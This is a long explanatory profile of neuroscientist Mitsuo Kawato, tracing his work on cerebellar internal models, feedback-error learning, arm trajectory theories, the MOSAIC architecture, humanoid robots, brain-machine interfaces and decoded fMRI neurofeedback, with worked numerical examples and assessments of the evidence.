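# Mitsuo Kawato: his career, collaborators and work from motor control to metacognitive AI

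## From physics in Tokyo to a theory of movement in Osaka, 1976 to 1988

Mitsuo Kawato (born 12 November 1953) is a Japanese computational neuroscientist who has worked since 1988 at ATR (Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International), a research institute near Kyoto. His best-known idea is that the cerebellum learns internal models, neural circuits that simulate how the body or part of the outside world behaves. He won the 2017 C&C Prize for work in computing and communications, and ATR also lists the Japan Academy Prize for 2022. NEC's *Profile and Detailed Achievements of the Group A Recipient*, written when he won the C&C Prize, put the citations of his work at more than 30,000.

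In the lecture slides *計算論的神経科学* (Computational Neuroscience), Kawato defines computational neuroscience as the attempt to understand a brain function deeply enough to write a program, or build a machine, that performs the function in the same way as the brain. The definition fits his training, which combined physics and engineering. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's curriculum vitae, *Mitsuo Kawato*, lists a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Tokyo in 1976, then a master's (1978) and a doctorate (1981) in biophysical engineering from Osaka University. He stayed at Osaka as a research associate from 1981 and became a lecturer in 1987.

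In February 2018 he returned to the Tokyo physics department to give a talk. In the abstract, published by the University of Tokyo as *脳科学と物理学* (2017) (Brain Science and Physics), he calls how a physical and chemical brain produces consciousness one of the greatest mysteries left to science. He adds that physics and brain science are in a sense at opposite extremes, but seem to him to have drawn much closer over forty years. This remark doesn't explain why he himself moved from one to the other.

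Kawato's thesis, *Interactions Between Multiple Oscillators in the Biological Rhythms* (1981), shows what he brought with him from physics. It begins with statistical mechanics, which explains a gas by its molecules. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Kawato doubted that biology could be explained in the same way. He compared his own approach to thermodynamics, which describes how a whole system behaves without tracking its parts. He studied biological clocks: daily rhythms, pacemaker neurons, and circuits that fire in regular bursts. His main tool was the phase response curve, which plots how far a disturbance shifts the later beats of a rhythm against the point in the cycle when it occurs. Kawato used topology to prove general facts about such curves, then applied them to the daily rhythm by which fruit flies emerge from their pupae. He found that a single oscillator with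 two variables could not reproduce the fly data, but a model with two interacting oscillators could. He also showed that two electrically connected neurons can settle into firing either together or alternately, with both patterns stable.

The people around Kawato connected this work, which did not concern reaching for things, to his later theory of movement. Ryoji Suzuki, a professor of biophysical engineering, guided his thesis and later co-wrote the papers on movement. Suzuki also examined the thesis of another student, Yamanishi (1980). *ヒトのフィンガータッピングの研究* (A Study of Human Finger Tapping) traced the variability of people's tapping to two kinds of control, feedback and feedforward (commands prepared in advance). Kawato had published on tapping with Yamanishi and Suzuki in 1979. Nakaakira Tsukahara, one of Kawato's examiners, studied how connections change in the red nucleus, a relay between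 the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Tsukahara and Kawato published a model of learning in that circuit in 1982, and the theory of movement grew out of that model.

### Why a fast arm needs a model

*A Hierarchical Neural-Network Model for Control and Learning of Voluntary Movement* (Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki, 1987) describes three problems the brain must solve when a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water. The brain must choose one path for the hand out of infinitely many, translate that path from visual space into joint angles or muscle lengths, and find the muscle forces that will move the arm along it. The model deals with the third problem.

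Feedback alone is too slow and too weak to provide them for fast movements. In feedback control, the brain compares where the arm is with where it should be and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. But the loop from the muscles to the cerebral cortex and back takes 40 to 60 milliseconds, so by the time a correction arrives, a fast arm has left the position it was meant to correct. The corrections are also weak, and strengthening them doesn't help much, because a strong correction that comes late can make the arm oscillate. According to Kawato, this is why people learning a movement start slowly. With practice they prepare more of it in advance and can speed up.

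Preparing a command in advance takes some knowledge of how the arm will respond, and an internal model holds that knowledge. It comes in two forms:

- A forward model predicts the result of a motor command. It receives a copy of the command and computes the movement that will follow.
- An inverse model runs the other way. It receives the desired movement and computes the command needed to produce it.

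For a block on a frictionless table, Newton's law gives both the forward and inverse models. The forward model divides force by mass to get acceleration, and the inverse model multiplies the desired acceleration by mass to get force. Applying one after the other returns the original input, so a perfect inverse model would be an ideal controller, as Kawato and Cortese (2021) point out in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (the same paper extends internal models to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes). An arm is much harder to model than a block because its joints push on one another as they move, and the forces depend nonlinearly on posture and speed.

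Kawato and his co-authors placed both models in the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain, below the cerebral hemispheres. They had good reason to do so, since David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 had each proposed that the cerebellum learns at the synapses between its parallel fibres and its large output neurons, the Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell also receives input from a climbing fibre. In Marr's and Albus's models, a parallel-fibre synapse changes strength when both inputs are active together, so the climbing fibre can provide a teaching signal. The physiologist Masao Ito had suggested in 1970 that the loop between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum serves as a reference model for movements made without feedback. In 1982, he and his colleagues demonstrated the kind of synaptic change that the learning theory required.

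By then the theory already gave a good account of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns, but it could not yet explain voluntary movement. Kawato added a claim about what the cerebellum learns and what the teaching signal contains. In the 1987 model, the inner parts of the cerebellum acquire a forward model, since they receive both a copy of the motor command and sensory feedback about the result. The brain can use this forward model to correct a predicted error without waiting for the real one, because the loop between cortex and cerebellum takes only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The outer part, which is especially large in humans, receives no direct input from the body. It has access to the desired movement and the motor command, and Kawato and his co-authors placed the inverse model there.

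### Learning with nobody to supply the answer

A forward model is easy to train because it predicts a movement, and its error is the difference between that prediction and the movement the senses detect. An inverse model is harder to train. Its output is a motor command, so its error is the difference between that command and the correct one. The brain does not have the correct command, and if it did, it would not need an inverse model. The senses can detect that the hand went ten centimetres too far to the left, but this is an error in position, and the inverse model needs a correction to the forces at the shoulder and elbow.

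The 1987 paper's answer was to use the feedback controller as the teacher. Feedback is too slow to run a fast movement well, but it already does the required translation: it takes in an error of position and puts out a force. The force that reaches the arm is the sum of two parts,

total command = feedforward command + feedback command,

where the feedforward part comes from the inverse model. If the inverse model were perfect, feedback would have nothing left to do. Whatever feedback does contribute is therefore a rough measure of what the inverse model got wrong, already in units of force. The learning rule changes each synaptic weight at a rate proportional to the product of that synapse's input and the feedback command. This is feedback-error learning, a name that came into use after the 1987 paper.

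The block on the table illustrates the rule in an idealised case where feedback supplies exactly the missing force. If the block's true mass is 2 and the desired acceleration is 3, it needs a force of 2 × 3 = 6. An inverse model that estimates the mass as 1 supplies 1 × 3 = 3, and feedback supplies the other 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate then grows by 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 (learning rate times input times feedback command), to 1.9.

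| Attempt | Estimated mass | Feedforward force | Feedback force | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 5.97 | 0.03 | 1.999 |

The learner is never given the mass (2) or the correct force (6). Feedback supplies half of the force on the first attempt and almost none by the third.

Learning in this example can also fail. With an acceleration of 3, each attempt multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1 × 3², which is 0.1. With an acceleration of 5, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 5², or −1.5, so each attempt overshoots and leaves the estimate further from the true value. Practising slower movements or using a smaller learning rate prevents this.

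It's less clear that the scheme should work with a real arm. Kawato and colleagues proved that their learning rule finds the best available weights when the network receives the true input and output of the system it is copying, provided that synapses change slowly compared with movements. The inverse model doesn't meet the first condition, because it receives the intended movement rather than the one the arm made. They acknowledged this gap and used simulations to test the scheme. Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal published proofs of stability and convergence for feedback-error learning in 2004.

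The simulated arm had three joints and weighed 25 kilograms, closer to an industrial robot than to a person. The inverse model started with all its weights at zero, so feedback initially supplied all the commands. The arm then repeated one 30-second pattern forty times, with joints turning at up to about 500 degrees per second. After those 20 minutes, the feedback command had shrunk to almost nothing, and the arm's actual path was indistinguishable from the desired one on the plot. A more telling test used a different movement, about twice as fast. The arm lagged and overshot on it before training, but followed it closely after training on the old pattern alone. Earlier schemes, including one by Albus, had stored commands for particular movements in a table, so they couldn't handle movements that weren't in it. This network had learned something about the arm that carried over to a new movement.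 In the authors' words, "The student eventually surpassed the teacher," since the feedback controller that trained the network could never have made the fast movement so well.

The network still needed reasonably good feedback to learn from. When the authors weakened the feedback, the weights diverged and the network learned nothing. Halving the speed of the practice movement fixed this, but training then took 40 minutes. They suggested that the forward model could help by improving the corrections early on, which would give the inverse model a better signal to learn from. They didn't test this, because simulating the forward model as well was more than their computer could handle.

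The simulated network was also given much of the information it needed. It built its commands by weighting 26 fixed mathematical functions of the desired joint angles, which Kawato and his colleagues had taken from the arm's own equations of motion, so it had to learn only the coefficients. When they added 20 superfluous functions, the network learned almost as well, and they concluded that very incomplete knowledge of a system is enough to control it. That seems too strong, since the functions that mattered were still in the set. The approach also scales badly. They estimated that the number of functions grows with the fourth power of the number of joints, to about 900 for a six-jointed robot and to "astronomical" figures for a human arm with all its muscles.

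When the load in the simulated hand jumped from 1 to 3 kilograms, the network adapted within five minutes but lost what it had learned about the lighter load. People don't have to relearn how to move their arm each time they put down a suitcase. Kawato and his colleagues suggested that the brain keeps separate sets of functions for separate situations and that higher centres choose among them. They did not explain how the choice is made, a problem Kawato took up in the 1990s.

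In 1987 there was little evidence for the model from real brains. The model implies that damage to the circuit linking the red nucleus, the cerebellum and the inferior olive (the source of the climbing fibres) would cause tremor and abolish motor learning, and physiologists had reported both. But Ito had already explained the loss of learning with Marr's theory, so that finding couldn't favour one account over the other. More direct tests, using recordings from monkeys and brain imaging in humans, came only after Kawato had left Osaka.

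### Which path the hand takes

The 1987 model takes the desired path as given. Kawato worked on the choice of path in parallel, with Suzuki and Yoji Uno. When people move a hand between two points in front of them, the hand follows a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan had explained this in 1985 by supposing that the brain makes the hand's motion as smooth as possible, in the sense of minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989), in *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement*, found it strange that the best path should have nothing to do with the length of the arm, the load or any outside force. They proposed that the brain smooths the torques, the turning forces at the joints. Their minimum torque-change model picks the movement with the smallest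 value of

C = ½ ∫ Σᵢ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt,

where τᵢ is the torque from the i-th muscle or motor, and the integral runs over the whole movement.

The two theories agree for short reaches in front of the body, so Uno and colleagues tested movements for which their predictions differ. Minimum jerk predicts a straight line between any two points, regardless of the arm's posture or the forces on it. Minimum torque-change predicts a gentle curve when the arm starts out stretched to the side, and a curved path when a spring pulls on the hand. The predictions also differ when the hand must pass through a point to one side of the straight line. Minimum jerk predicts mirror-image movements for matching points on the near and far sides, whereas minimum torque-change predicts that the hand will speed up and slow down once when passing through the far point and twice when passing through the near one. Uno and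 colleagues had people move a jointed handle across a table without seeing their arms, and the measured paths matched torque-change in each case. In the outstretched-arm test, which had sixteen participants, a few people sometimes moved in a rather straight line, but nobody's path curved in the direction opposite to the prediction. In the spring test, the paths varied at first and settled into the predicted shape only with practice. This is consistent with a theory in which the brain has to learn the forces involved, but it also means that the criterion describes skilled movements better than first attempts.

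The torque-change path takes more computation because, unlike the minimum-jerk path, it has no simple formula. Kawato and his colleagues found it by repeated approximation, in about ten rounds for a typical reach. Their method computes the path and the torques together, whereas the inverse model in the 1987 model needs a finished path before it can compute the forces. Kawato next asked how neurons could do such a calculation. *Trajectory Formation of Arm Movement by Cascade Neural Network Model* (Kawato, Maeda and colleagues, 1989) proposed a network that first learns a forward model of the arm and then uses it to find the smoothest torques. The report came out at ATR, which Kawato had joined as a senior researcher in 1988.

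## Building and testing the theory at ATR, 1988 to 2003

ATR was two years old when Kawato joined it. Japan had privatised its telephone monopoly, NTT, in 1985. The government then set up the Japan Key Technology Center, which used dividends from the state's NTT shares to support research led by private companies. According to ATR's *A Company Founded to Pursue Basic Research*, ATR opened in March 1986 as a stock company for basic research in telecommunications. After a visit, Kahaner (1990) reported in *The Advanced Telecommunication Research Institute (ATR)* that companies provided about a third of its support and the government provided the rest. The Center's investment ended in fiscal 2000, which by ATR's own account put the institute's survival at risk.

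Kawato says on his ATR page that Toshio Inui invited him to ATR. He started in the Cognitive Processes Department of ATR's Auditory and Visual Perception Research Laboratories and became its supervisor in 1989. In 1992 he became head of Department 3 in the new Human Information Processing Research Laboratories.

In 1993, Kawato and his colleagues Hayakawa and Inui applied forward and inverse models to vision. The image on the retina depends on the shapes of objects, their surfaces and the light falling on them. Seeing means working backwards from this image to the scene, which usually takes many rounds of calculation, yet people take in a scene too quickly for that. In the forward-inverse optics model, connections from lower to higher visual areas act as an inverse model and make a quick estimate of the scene. Connections running back down act as a forward model and compute the image that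 this estimate implies. Any mismatch with the actual image goes back up to correct the estimate. Kawato and Cortese say this is the scheme that Rajesh Rao, Dana Ballard and Karl Friston later called predictive coding, now an influential theory of perception, though they credit earlier work by Stephen Grossberg, Ennio Mingolla and David Mumford as the motivation for the model.

### Looking for an inverse model in monkeys

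According to the 1987 theory, part of the cerebellum computes motor commands as an inverse model. Feedback-error learning added the claim that climbing fibres carry the error in those commands. Testing this in single neurons required a simple movement to study and a laboratory that could record from monkeys. Kenji Kawano's group at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory had both, and Kawato has said he was very lucky to have the chance to work with them. Kawato developed the cerebellar models with Hiroaki Gomi, a researcher seconded from NTT. Shidara, Kawano, Gomi and Kawato published the first results in 1993.

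They studied the ocular following response, a reflex in which the eyes track a large moving scene. An eye is much easier to model than an arm because it has no interacting joints and never picks up a load. If Purkinje cells send out the command that an inverse model would compute, their firing should match

firing rate = a × acceleration + b × velocity + c × position + constant,

with the eye's movement measured 10 milliseconds after the firing, to allow for conduction delay. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato (1998), in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, report a good fit for most of the cells. An enlarged analysis by Gomi, Shidara and colleagues (1994), in *Using an Inverse Dynamics Representation to Reconstruct Temporal Firing Patterns*, gives a more modest count: the equation reconstructed 109 of 232 firing patterns well, with reliable coefficients, in data from 30 cells.

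A good fit alone would prove little, since an equation with four free parameters can match many smooth curves. It is more persuasive that the same equation did poorly on cells in two areas that supply this part of the cerebellum with visual information. Between them, those cells preferred every direction of motion, whereas the Purkinje cells preferred motion either downward or towards their own side of the head, in line with the pull of the eye muscles. So somewhere between input and output, visual information becomes something close to a command for the monkey's eye muscles.

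The climbing fibres presented another difficulty because they fire only once or twice a second, which seems too seldom to convey a detailed error. But when the researchers averaged many trials, the probability of firing rose and fell in a detailed pattern, roughly the mirror image of the Purkinje cell's ordinary output. A synapse that changes slowly could therefore learn the pattern over many repetitions. The evidence that the climbing fibres signal error in terms of motor commands was mixed. The preferred directions of their signals matched the axes of the muscles, but the timing followed the slip of the image across the retina more closely than it followed the motor command.

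Wolpert and colleagues acknowledged that this direct support came from one small region and one type of eye movement, but they believed the principle held throughout the cerebellum because its wiring is so uniform. That's a reasonable hypothesis, though similar circuits can do different jobs when they receive different inputs. Even in this region the inverse model seemed incomplete, because its position term had the opposite sign to the one needed to hold the eye in place. Other brain areas would have to supply that part of the command.

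### Whether muscle springs could do the work

A rival theory, equilibrium-point control, held that the brain could avoid these calculations. Muscles and reflexes behave like springs, so the brain might move the springs' resting position along the desired path and let them pull the arm after it. In fast movements, this works only if the springs are stiff. A spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre pulls with 10 newtons when its resting position is 2 centimetres ahead of the hand. At 100 newtons per metre, the resting position has to be 10 centimetres ahead to produce the same force, and it must then fall behind the hand when the arm brakes. With soft springs, the brain would therefore have to work out a complicated resting path, which takes much the same knowledge of the arm as an inverse model does.

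Gomi and Kawato built a robotic handle to measure how stiff people's arms are while they reach, and found that the stiffness was low (*Equilibrium-Point Control Hypothesis Examined by Measured Arm Stiffness*, 1996). They used the stiffness, the path of the arm and the torques at its joints to calculate where the equilibrium point must have been at each moment. Its speed profile didn't resemble the hand's. In a follow-up paper, *Human arm stiffness and equilibrium-point trajectory during multi-joint movement* (1997), they concluded that the brain needs internal models of the things it controls.

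Defenders of equilibrium-point control replied in 1998 with a simulated arm that had more realistic muscles and reflexes. They drove it with a simple, steady shift of the equilibrium point, but when they applied Gomi and Kawato's method to the simulated movements, it returned a complicated equilibrium path. Kawato objected that the simulation ignored the dynamics of the robotic handle and that nobody had validated its muscle model quantitatively.

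The reply shows how much the 1996 result depends on treating muscles as simple springs. The measurements are strong evidence against the version in which soft, simple springs follow an equilibrium path that looks like the actual movement, but they do not rule out more elaborate versions. Kawato's group later found a role for the springs too, as people learned to stiffen the hand in advance when the surroundings made it unstable.

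### MOSAIC

The simulated arm of 1987 lost what it had learned about a light load when it adapted to a heavy one. In 1993 Gomi and Kawato tried to solve this with a mixture of experts, in which a central network learns which of several specialised networks to use. The system could learn to handle several objects, but only after careful tuning of many parameters.

Kawato found a better solution with Daniel Wolpert, a neuroscientist at the Institute of Neurology in London. They collaborated between London and Kyoto, with support from British funders and the international Human Frontier Science Program. According to ATR's *Mitsuo Kawato Publication List*, their joint papers date from 1998 to 2005. *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control* (Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) is the central one. The name MOSAIC appeared in the title of a 2001 paper with Masahiko Haruno of ATR.

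The hard part is choosing a controller. A controller's error can show that it doesn't suit the situation, but not which other controller would. Trying the others one by one would be slow and clumsy. Wolpert and Kawato therefore paired each inverse model with a forward model. Every forward model can receive a copy of the same command and predict what will happen, so a single movement tests them all. The pair whose forward model predicts best then gets most of the control.

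Suppose someone picks up a milk carton that looks full but is empty, and that their brain has one module for full cartons and one for empty ones. Besides its pair of models, each module has a responsibility predictor, which estimates from sight, sound or the person's plans how relevant the module will be. With made-up numbers, the lift goes as follows:

1. The carton looks full, so the responsibility predictors give 0.9 to the full-carton module and 0.1 to the empty-carton module.
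2. The inverse models compute lifting forces of 10 newtons for a full carton and 1 newton for an empty one. The command is their weighted sum, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 newtons.
3. Both forward models receive a copy of this command and predict the movement. The carton shoots upwards, as the empty-carton model predicted. The full-carton model's prediction is wrong by 2 units.
4. The errors and the initial estimates together determine each module's responsibility signal,

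   λᵢ = pᵢ exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²),

   where pᵢ is the initial estimate, eᵢ is the prediction error, and σ sets how harshly errors count. With σ = 1, the full-carton module scores 0.9 × exp(−4), or about 0.016, and the empty-carton module scores 0.1 × exp(0) = 0.1. Dividing each score by their total gives responsibilities of 0.14 and 0.86.
5. The new responsibilities weight the next command, and the lifting force drops to about 2.3 newtons.
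6. The same numbers control learning. Each module corrects itself in proportion to its responsibility, so the full-carton module changes little because of a mistake about an empty carton.

The formula in step 4 is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In probabilistic terms, the initial estimate is the prior probability that a module fits the situation, and the responsibility signal is that probability updated after the results are known. The responsibility predictors learn to match these updated values, so they improve with experience. MOSAIC's inverse models still learn from the feedback command, as in 1987, but each now receives only its share of the correction, which protects old skills while new ones form.

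MOSAIC can also blend modules. Earlier engineering systems switched to whichever controller had the most accurate forward model, so only one controller could act at a time. Wolpert and Kawato thought blending was fundamental to skilled movement. Even if 32 modules could only be on or off, they would allow about four billion combinations, enough for a different one every second of a very long life.

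Some behaviour already suggested separate modules. People may need many trials to adapt to distorting goggles or a robot that pushes on their hand, but they often return to normal almost at once when the disturbance stops, and they adapt faster the next time. This looks more like switching between stored models than rewriting one. In an experiment by Zoubin Ghahramani and Wolpert, people learned two conflicting relations between what they saw and where their hand was, one for each of two starting positions. When they started from positions in between, their movements blended the two smoothly, as expected of a modular system.

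Other results gave the theory less support. Coloured lights, for example, didn't enable people to keep two opposing force patterns apart. Wolpert and Kawato suggested that lights matter too little in ordinary behaviour to call up separate modules. That may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute unless there is an independent way to tell which cues should work.

Wolpert and Kawato's 1998 paper contained no simulations. Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (1998) provided them in *Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning and Control*, where the simulated system learned to manipulate several objects and choose suitable controllers for them. Wolpert and Kawato had also predicted that, if the modules are in the cerebellum, brain imaging should show different tools activating different parts of it.

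### Finding a new tool in the cerebellum

By then Kawato was directing a larger programme, the Dynamic Brain Project, which ran from October 1996 to September 2001. It was funded under ERATO, a research scheme of the Japan Science and Technology Corporation (JST, now the Japan Science and Technology Agency). According to its ATR page, the project aimed to reproduce human cognition and sensory-motor learning in programs and robots. JST's evaluation report lists three groups: computational neurophysiology, led by Kenji Doya; computational psychology, led by Hiroshi Imamizu; and computational learning, led by Stefan Schaal.

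Imamizu's group looked for internal models in people. Earlier scans had shown that activity in the cerebellum rises when someone starts to learn a task and falls as they improve. Researchers often concluded that the cerebellum helps with early learning but doesn't store the result. MOSAIC could explain the fall another way. At first, every candidate module receives the error signal, so a wide area is active. As the error shrinks, only the small area that has acquired the new model stays active. The large fall in error-related activity could have hidden this remaining activity.

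Imamizu, Miyauchi and colleagues tested this in *Human cerebellar activity reflecting an acquired internal model of a new tool* (2000), using a computer mouse whose cursor they rotated by 120 degrees around the centre of the screen. Seven people lay in an fMRI scanner and used the mouse to follow a randomly moving target. They did eleven sessions of just over nine minutes, alternating between the rotated mouse and an ordinary one. Their errors with the rotated mouse fell and then levelled off, and activity in the outer parts of the cerebellum also shrank. But they still made slightly larger errors than with the ordinary mouse, so the remaining activity might have reflected the remaining error.

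To rule this out, the researchers sped up the ordinary mouse's target until people made equally large errors with both mice. On average, this target moved 2.7 times as fast as the one for the rotated mouse, and people moved the ordinary mouse 2.4 times as far. All of them said the ordinary mouse took more effort and attention. Even so, an area near the posterior superior fissure, a groove in the cerebellum, was more active when they used the rotated mouse. Error can't explain the difference because it was equal, and the extra movement, effort and attention should have made the area more active with the ordinary mouse.

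A stored model of the mouse is the best remaining explanation, as Imamizu and his colleagues concluded. But they reached that conclusion by ruling out alternatives in a study of seven people, and the scans couldn't show whether the model was forward, inverse or both. JST's *KAWATO Dynamic Brain* also shows that cerebellar activity differed between two kinds of altered mouse, which fits the prediction about separate tools. In the 2000 paper, Imamizu and his colleagues also speculated that the cerebellum holds models of concepts, symbols and language. The mouse experiment didn't test this, but over the next two decades Kawato pursued the idea that internal models extend beyond movement.

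### A humanoid robot

The project also tested its theories on robots. Schaal, Christopher Atkeson, Kawato and others turned theories of how the brain learns internal models into statistical learning methods and ran them on DB, a humanoid robot with 30 active degrees of freedom (independently powered directions of movement). According to JST, DB showed that a machine can learn internal models of an entire humanoid body in real time. This partly answers the concern about scale raised in the 1987 paper, though it doesn't show that the brain learns in the same way. In a separate experiment, a robot with three segments learned to stand up by trial and error, rewarded for the height of its head and punished for falling over. In 2003 Kawato gave a reason for a telecommunications institute to do such work. He imagined robots standing in for distant callers, and argued that only a built-in model of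 the caller's brain could overcome the transmission delay.

### A rival theory and a revised teacher

In Kawato's hierarchical account of movement, the brain first chooses a path, then an inverse model converts it into commands. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan challenged this division in 2002 with optimal feedback control. In their theory, the brain has a rule for turning its current estimate of the body's state into the best next command, given the goal and the effort required, without first planning a path to follow. It corrects deviations that threaten the goal and ignores the rest. This accounts for why a skilled person's movements can vary a great deal between attempts while the result stays much the same, which is hard to explain if the brain is trying to reproduce one ideal path.

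Both theories benefit from a forward model, because sensory feedback arrives late and the brain must estimate what the body is doing now. But optimal feedback control doesn't need a desired path, or the inverse model that takes that path as input. The monkey recordings don't show which theory is right, because in ocular following the moving scene itself provides the path. Kawato and Cortese describe opinion since 2002 as swinging back and forth between hierarchical and "flat" models. Kawato still favours hierarchy, and in 2025 he and his colleagues published another hierarchical model of motor learning.

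New evidence about climbing fibres has forced a larger change to the theory. In the original version, these fibres signal errors in movement, but later recordings show that they also respond to expectations. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes an experiment by Ohmae and Medina in which mice learned to expect a puff of air to the eye. An unexpected puff was more likely to trigger climbing-fibre activity than an expected one, even when the mouse had failed to blink in time. If the fibres signalled only the failure to protect the eye, expectation should have made no difference.

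Rewards also affect climbing fibers. Heffley and Hull (2019), in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, found signals that predict reward in three regions of the mouse cerebellum. In monkeys, Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019), in *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, found that activity increased when a cue signaled a large reward. Reward size made no difference when the reward arrived or while the eyes were moving. A theory based only on movement errors doesn't predict this.

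Kawato has helped to revise the theory. In *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* (2025), Hoang, Tsutsumi, Kawato and colleagues analysed recordings from 6,445 Purkinje cells in 17 mice. The mice heard a high or a low tone. Licking brought a drink after the "go" tone and a 4.5-second timeout after the "no-go" tone. The researchers fitted a standard reinforcement-learning model to the licking to estimate how much reward each mouse expected on each trial. The reward-prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so it's strongly negative when a mouse still expects a drink after the no-go tone and gets a timeout.

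One component of the climbing-fibre activity was strong on these mistaken trials and faded as the mice learned, so it behaved like a reward-prediction error with the sign reversed. The corresponding component for the go tone, however, rose with the reward-prediction error across all trials, and showed the expected negative relation only among trials where the mouse correctly licked.

Hoang and colleagues proposed that separate groups of Purkinje cells learn the response to each tone. Climbing fibres still supervise each group's learning, as in the older theory, but their signals now concern reward. The researchers built a network of 5,000 simulated neurons that learns this way. Over 500 trials, its lick rate rose from 3.7 to 4.2 licks a second after the go tone and fell from 2.9 to 1.1 after the no-go tone. The simulation shows that the scheme can work, but it's weak evidence that mice use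 it, because the researchers built in both the separate groups and the error signals. The scheme places only part of reinforcement learning in the cerebellum. They found no sign that the region they recorded from learns to predict reward itself, and suggested that it receives the prediction error from a wider circuit that includes the cerebral cortex and the basal ganglia.

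## Directing ATR's brain laboratories, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 Kawato became director of the ATR Computational Neuroscience Laboratories. On 1 April 2004 ATR made him its first Fellow, a title for researchers of international standing, and named the cerebellar internal model as his most outstanding achievement. But over the next two decades, most of his new projects involved reading activity in living brains and trying to change it.

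National programmes paid for much of this work. JST appointed Kawato to lead Computational Brain, an international project that ran from 2004 to 2009, with Christopher Atkeson as his American counterpart. In 2008 he took charge of a programme on decoding and controlling brain information under PRESTO, another JST scheme. According to NEC, he also began directing the brain-machine interface hub of Japan's Strategic Research Program for Brain Sciences that year. A brain-machine interface turns brain activity into commands for a device.

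He became director of ATR's Brain Information Communication Research Laboratory Group in 2010. From 2016 he was also a special advisor to the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project at RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute. CiNet, a brain research centre that opened at Osaka University in 2011, lists him as a founder and as its vice director in 2022.

### A monkey in North Carolina and a robot in Kyoto

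Jun Morimoto of ATR and Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University connected a monkey in North Carolina to a humanoid robot in Kyoto over the internet, with signals travelling both ways. Duke and JST announced the result in January 2008. Kawato recalls the experiment on his ATR page as particularly memorable.

The robot was CB-i, which Computational Brain had built with the American company Sarcos as a successor to DB. It had 51 degrees of freedom. According to the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where Kawato had a visiting laboratory, hydraulic drives kept its main joints soft. Kawato described the set-up in *Brain controlled robots*, a 2008 commentary. While the monkey walked on a treadmill, electrodes recorded a few hundred neurons in its motor cortex. A computer at Duke estimated the monkey's leg movements from the firing rates and sent the estimate to Kyoto, where CB-i moved its legs to match.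 Video of the robot went back to a screen in front of the monkey. *The New York Times* reported that when the researchers stopped the treadmill, the monkey stood still but kept the robot's legs moving for about three minutes.

The transmission delay that had concerned Kawato in 2003 was manageable here. An ordinary internet connection and video streaming kept it to a fraction of a second, which was short enough for a steady, repetitive movement like walking, though catching a ball would be harder. Kawato called the result "locomotion-like movement", which is a weaker claim than saying that a monkey's brain can keep a humanoid upright.

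Few people would accept electrodes in the brain to operate a robot, so ATR also worked on measuring brain activity from outside the skull. In 2009, Kawato and his colleagues combined electroencephalography, which detects voltages on the scalp, with near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to follow blood flow. Spectroscopy is slower than electroencephalography but shows more precisely where activity occurs. Honda, a partner in the work, demonstrated the system with its robot ASIMO. A person imagined moving one of four parts of the body, and the computer identified the part correctly about 90% of the time.

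### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

In September 2008, Kawato gave a talk in Stockholm that the National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists as *Towards Manipulative Neuroscience based on Brain-Network-Interface*. Brain scans can show that a pattern of activity accompanies an experience or a skill, as the mouse experiment of 2000 did, but not that the pattern causes it. To test causation, researchers have to produce the pattern and see what follows, which is what "manipulative" refers to. In animals they can stimulate neurons directly. Kawato wanted a way to produce the patterns in people without surgery.

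Decoding made this possible. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes, each containing many neurons. In the visual cortex, neurons respond to edges at different angles, and most cubes contain slightly more neurons for some angles than for others. It is hard to tell from one cube what a person is looking at, but a program trained on many cubes can learn which pattern of activity goes with which angle. Yukiyasu Kamitani, who later became an ATR Fellow himself, pioneered this method.

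Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe, Yuka Sasaki and Kawato turned the decoder into a source of reward in *Perceptual learning incepted by decoded fMRI neurofeedback without stimulus presentation* (2011). Their question was whether activity in the early visual cortex is enough to make an adult better at seeing something. Ten people took part in the main experiment, which had four stages:

1. Each person took a test of how well they could identify three striped patterns, set at angles 60 degrees apart, through visual noise.
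2. They looked at the same patterns in the scanner while the researchers trained a decoder on activity in their early visual cortex. Given a new scan, the decoder estimated how likely each of the three angles was.
3. The researchers chose one angle as the target for each person and didn't tell them. For 5 or 10 days, the participants lay in the scanner with no stripes on the screen and tried to make a green disc grow by somehow changing their brain activity. The disc's size depended on the decoder's estimate for the target angle, and a larger disc earned more money.
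4. They took the visual test again.

If the decoder gives the target angle a likelihood of 0.3 on one attempt and 0.6 on the next, the second attempt produces a bigger disc and a bigger payment. The brain activity from that attempt then becomes a little more likely to recur. This is reinforcement learning applied to a pattern of brain activity instead of a movement. The person doesn't need to know what the pattern represents, and the participants in this experiment couldn't identify their target when asked.

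After training, participants were more sensitive to the target angle than to the two untrained angles, as *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research*, a later review, also reports. This result is convincing despite the small number of participants, because practice at the test or better concentration should have helped with all three angles. The researchers also reported that the target pattern arose only in the early visual cortex, which supports their conclusion that changes there are sufficient for this kind of learning. This conclusion is less secure, because fMRI can miss activity elsewhere that the analysis isn't designed to find.

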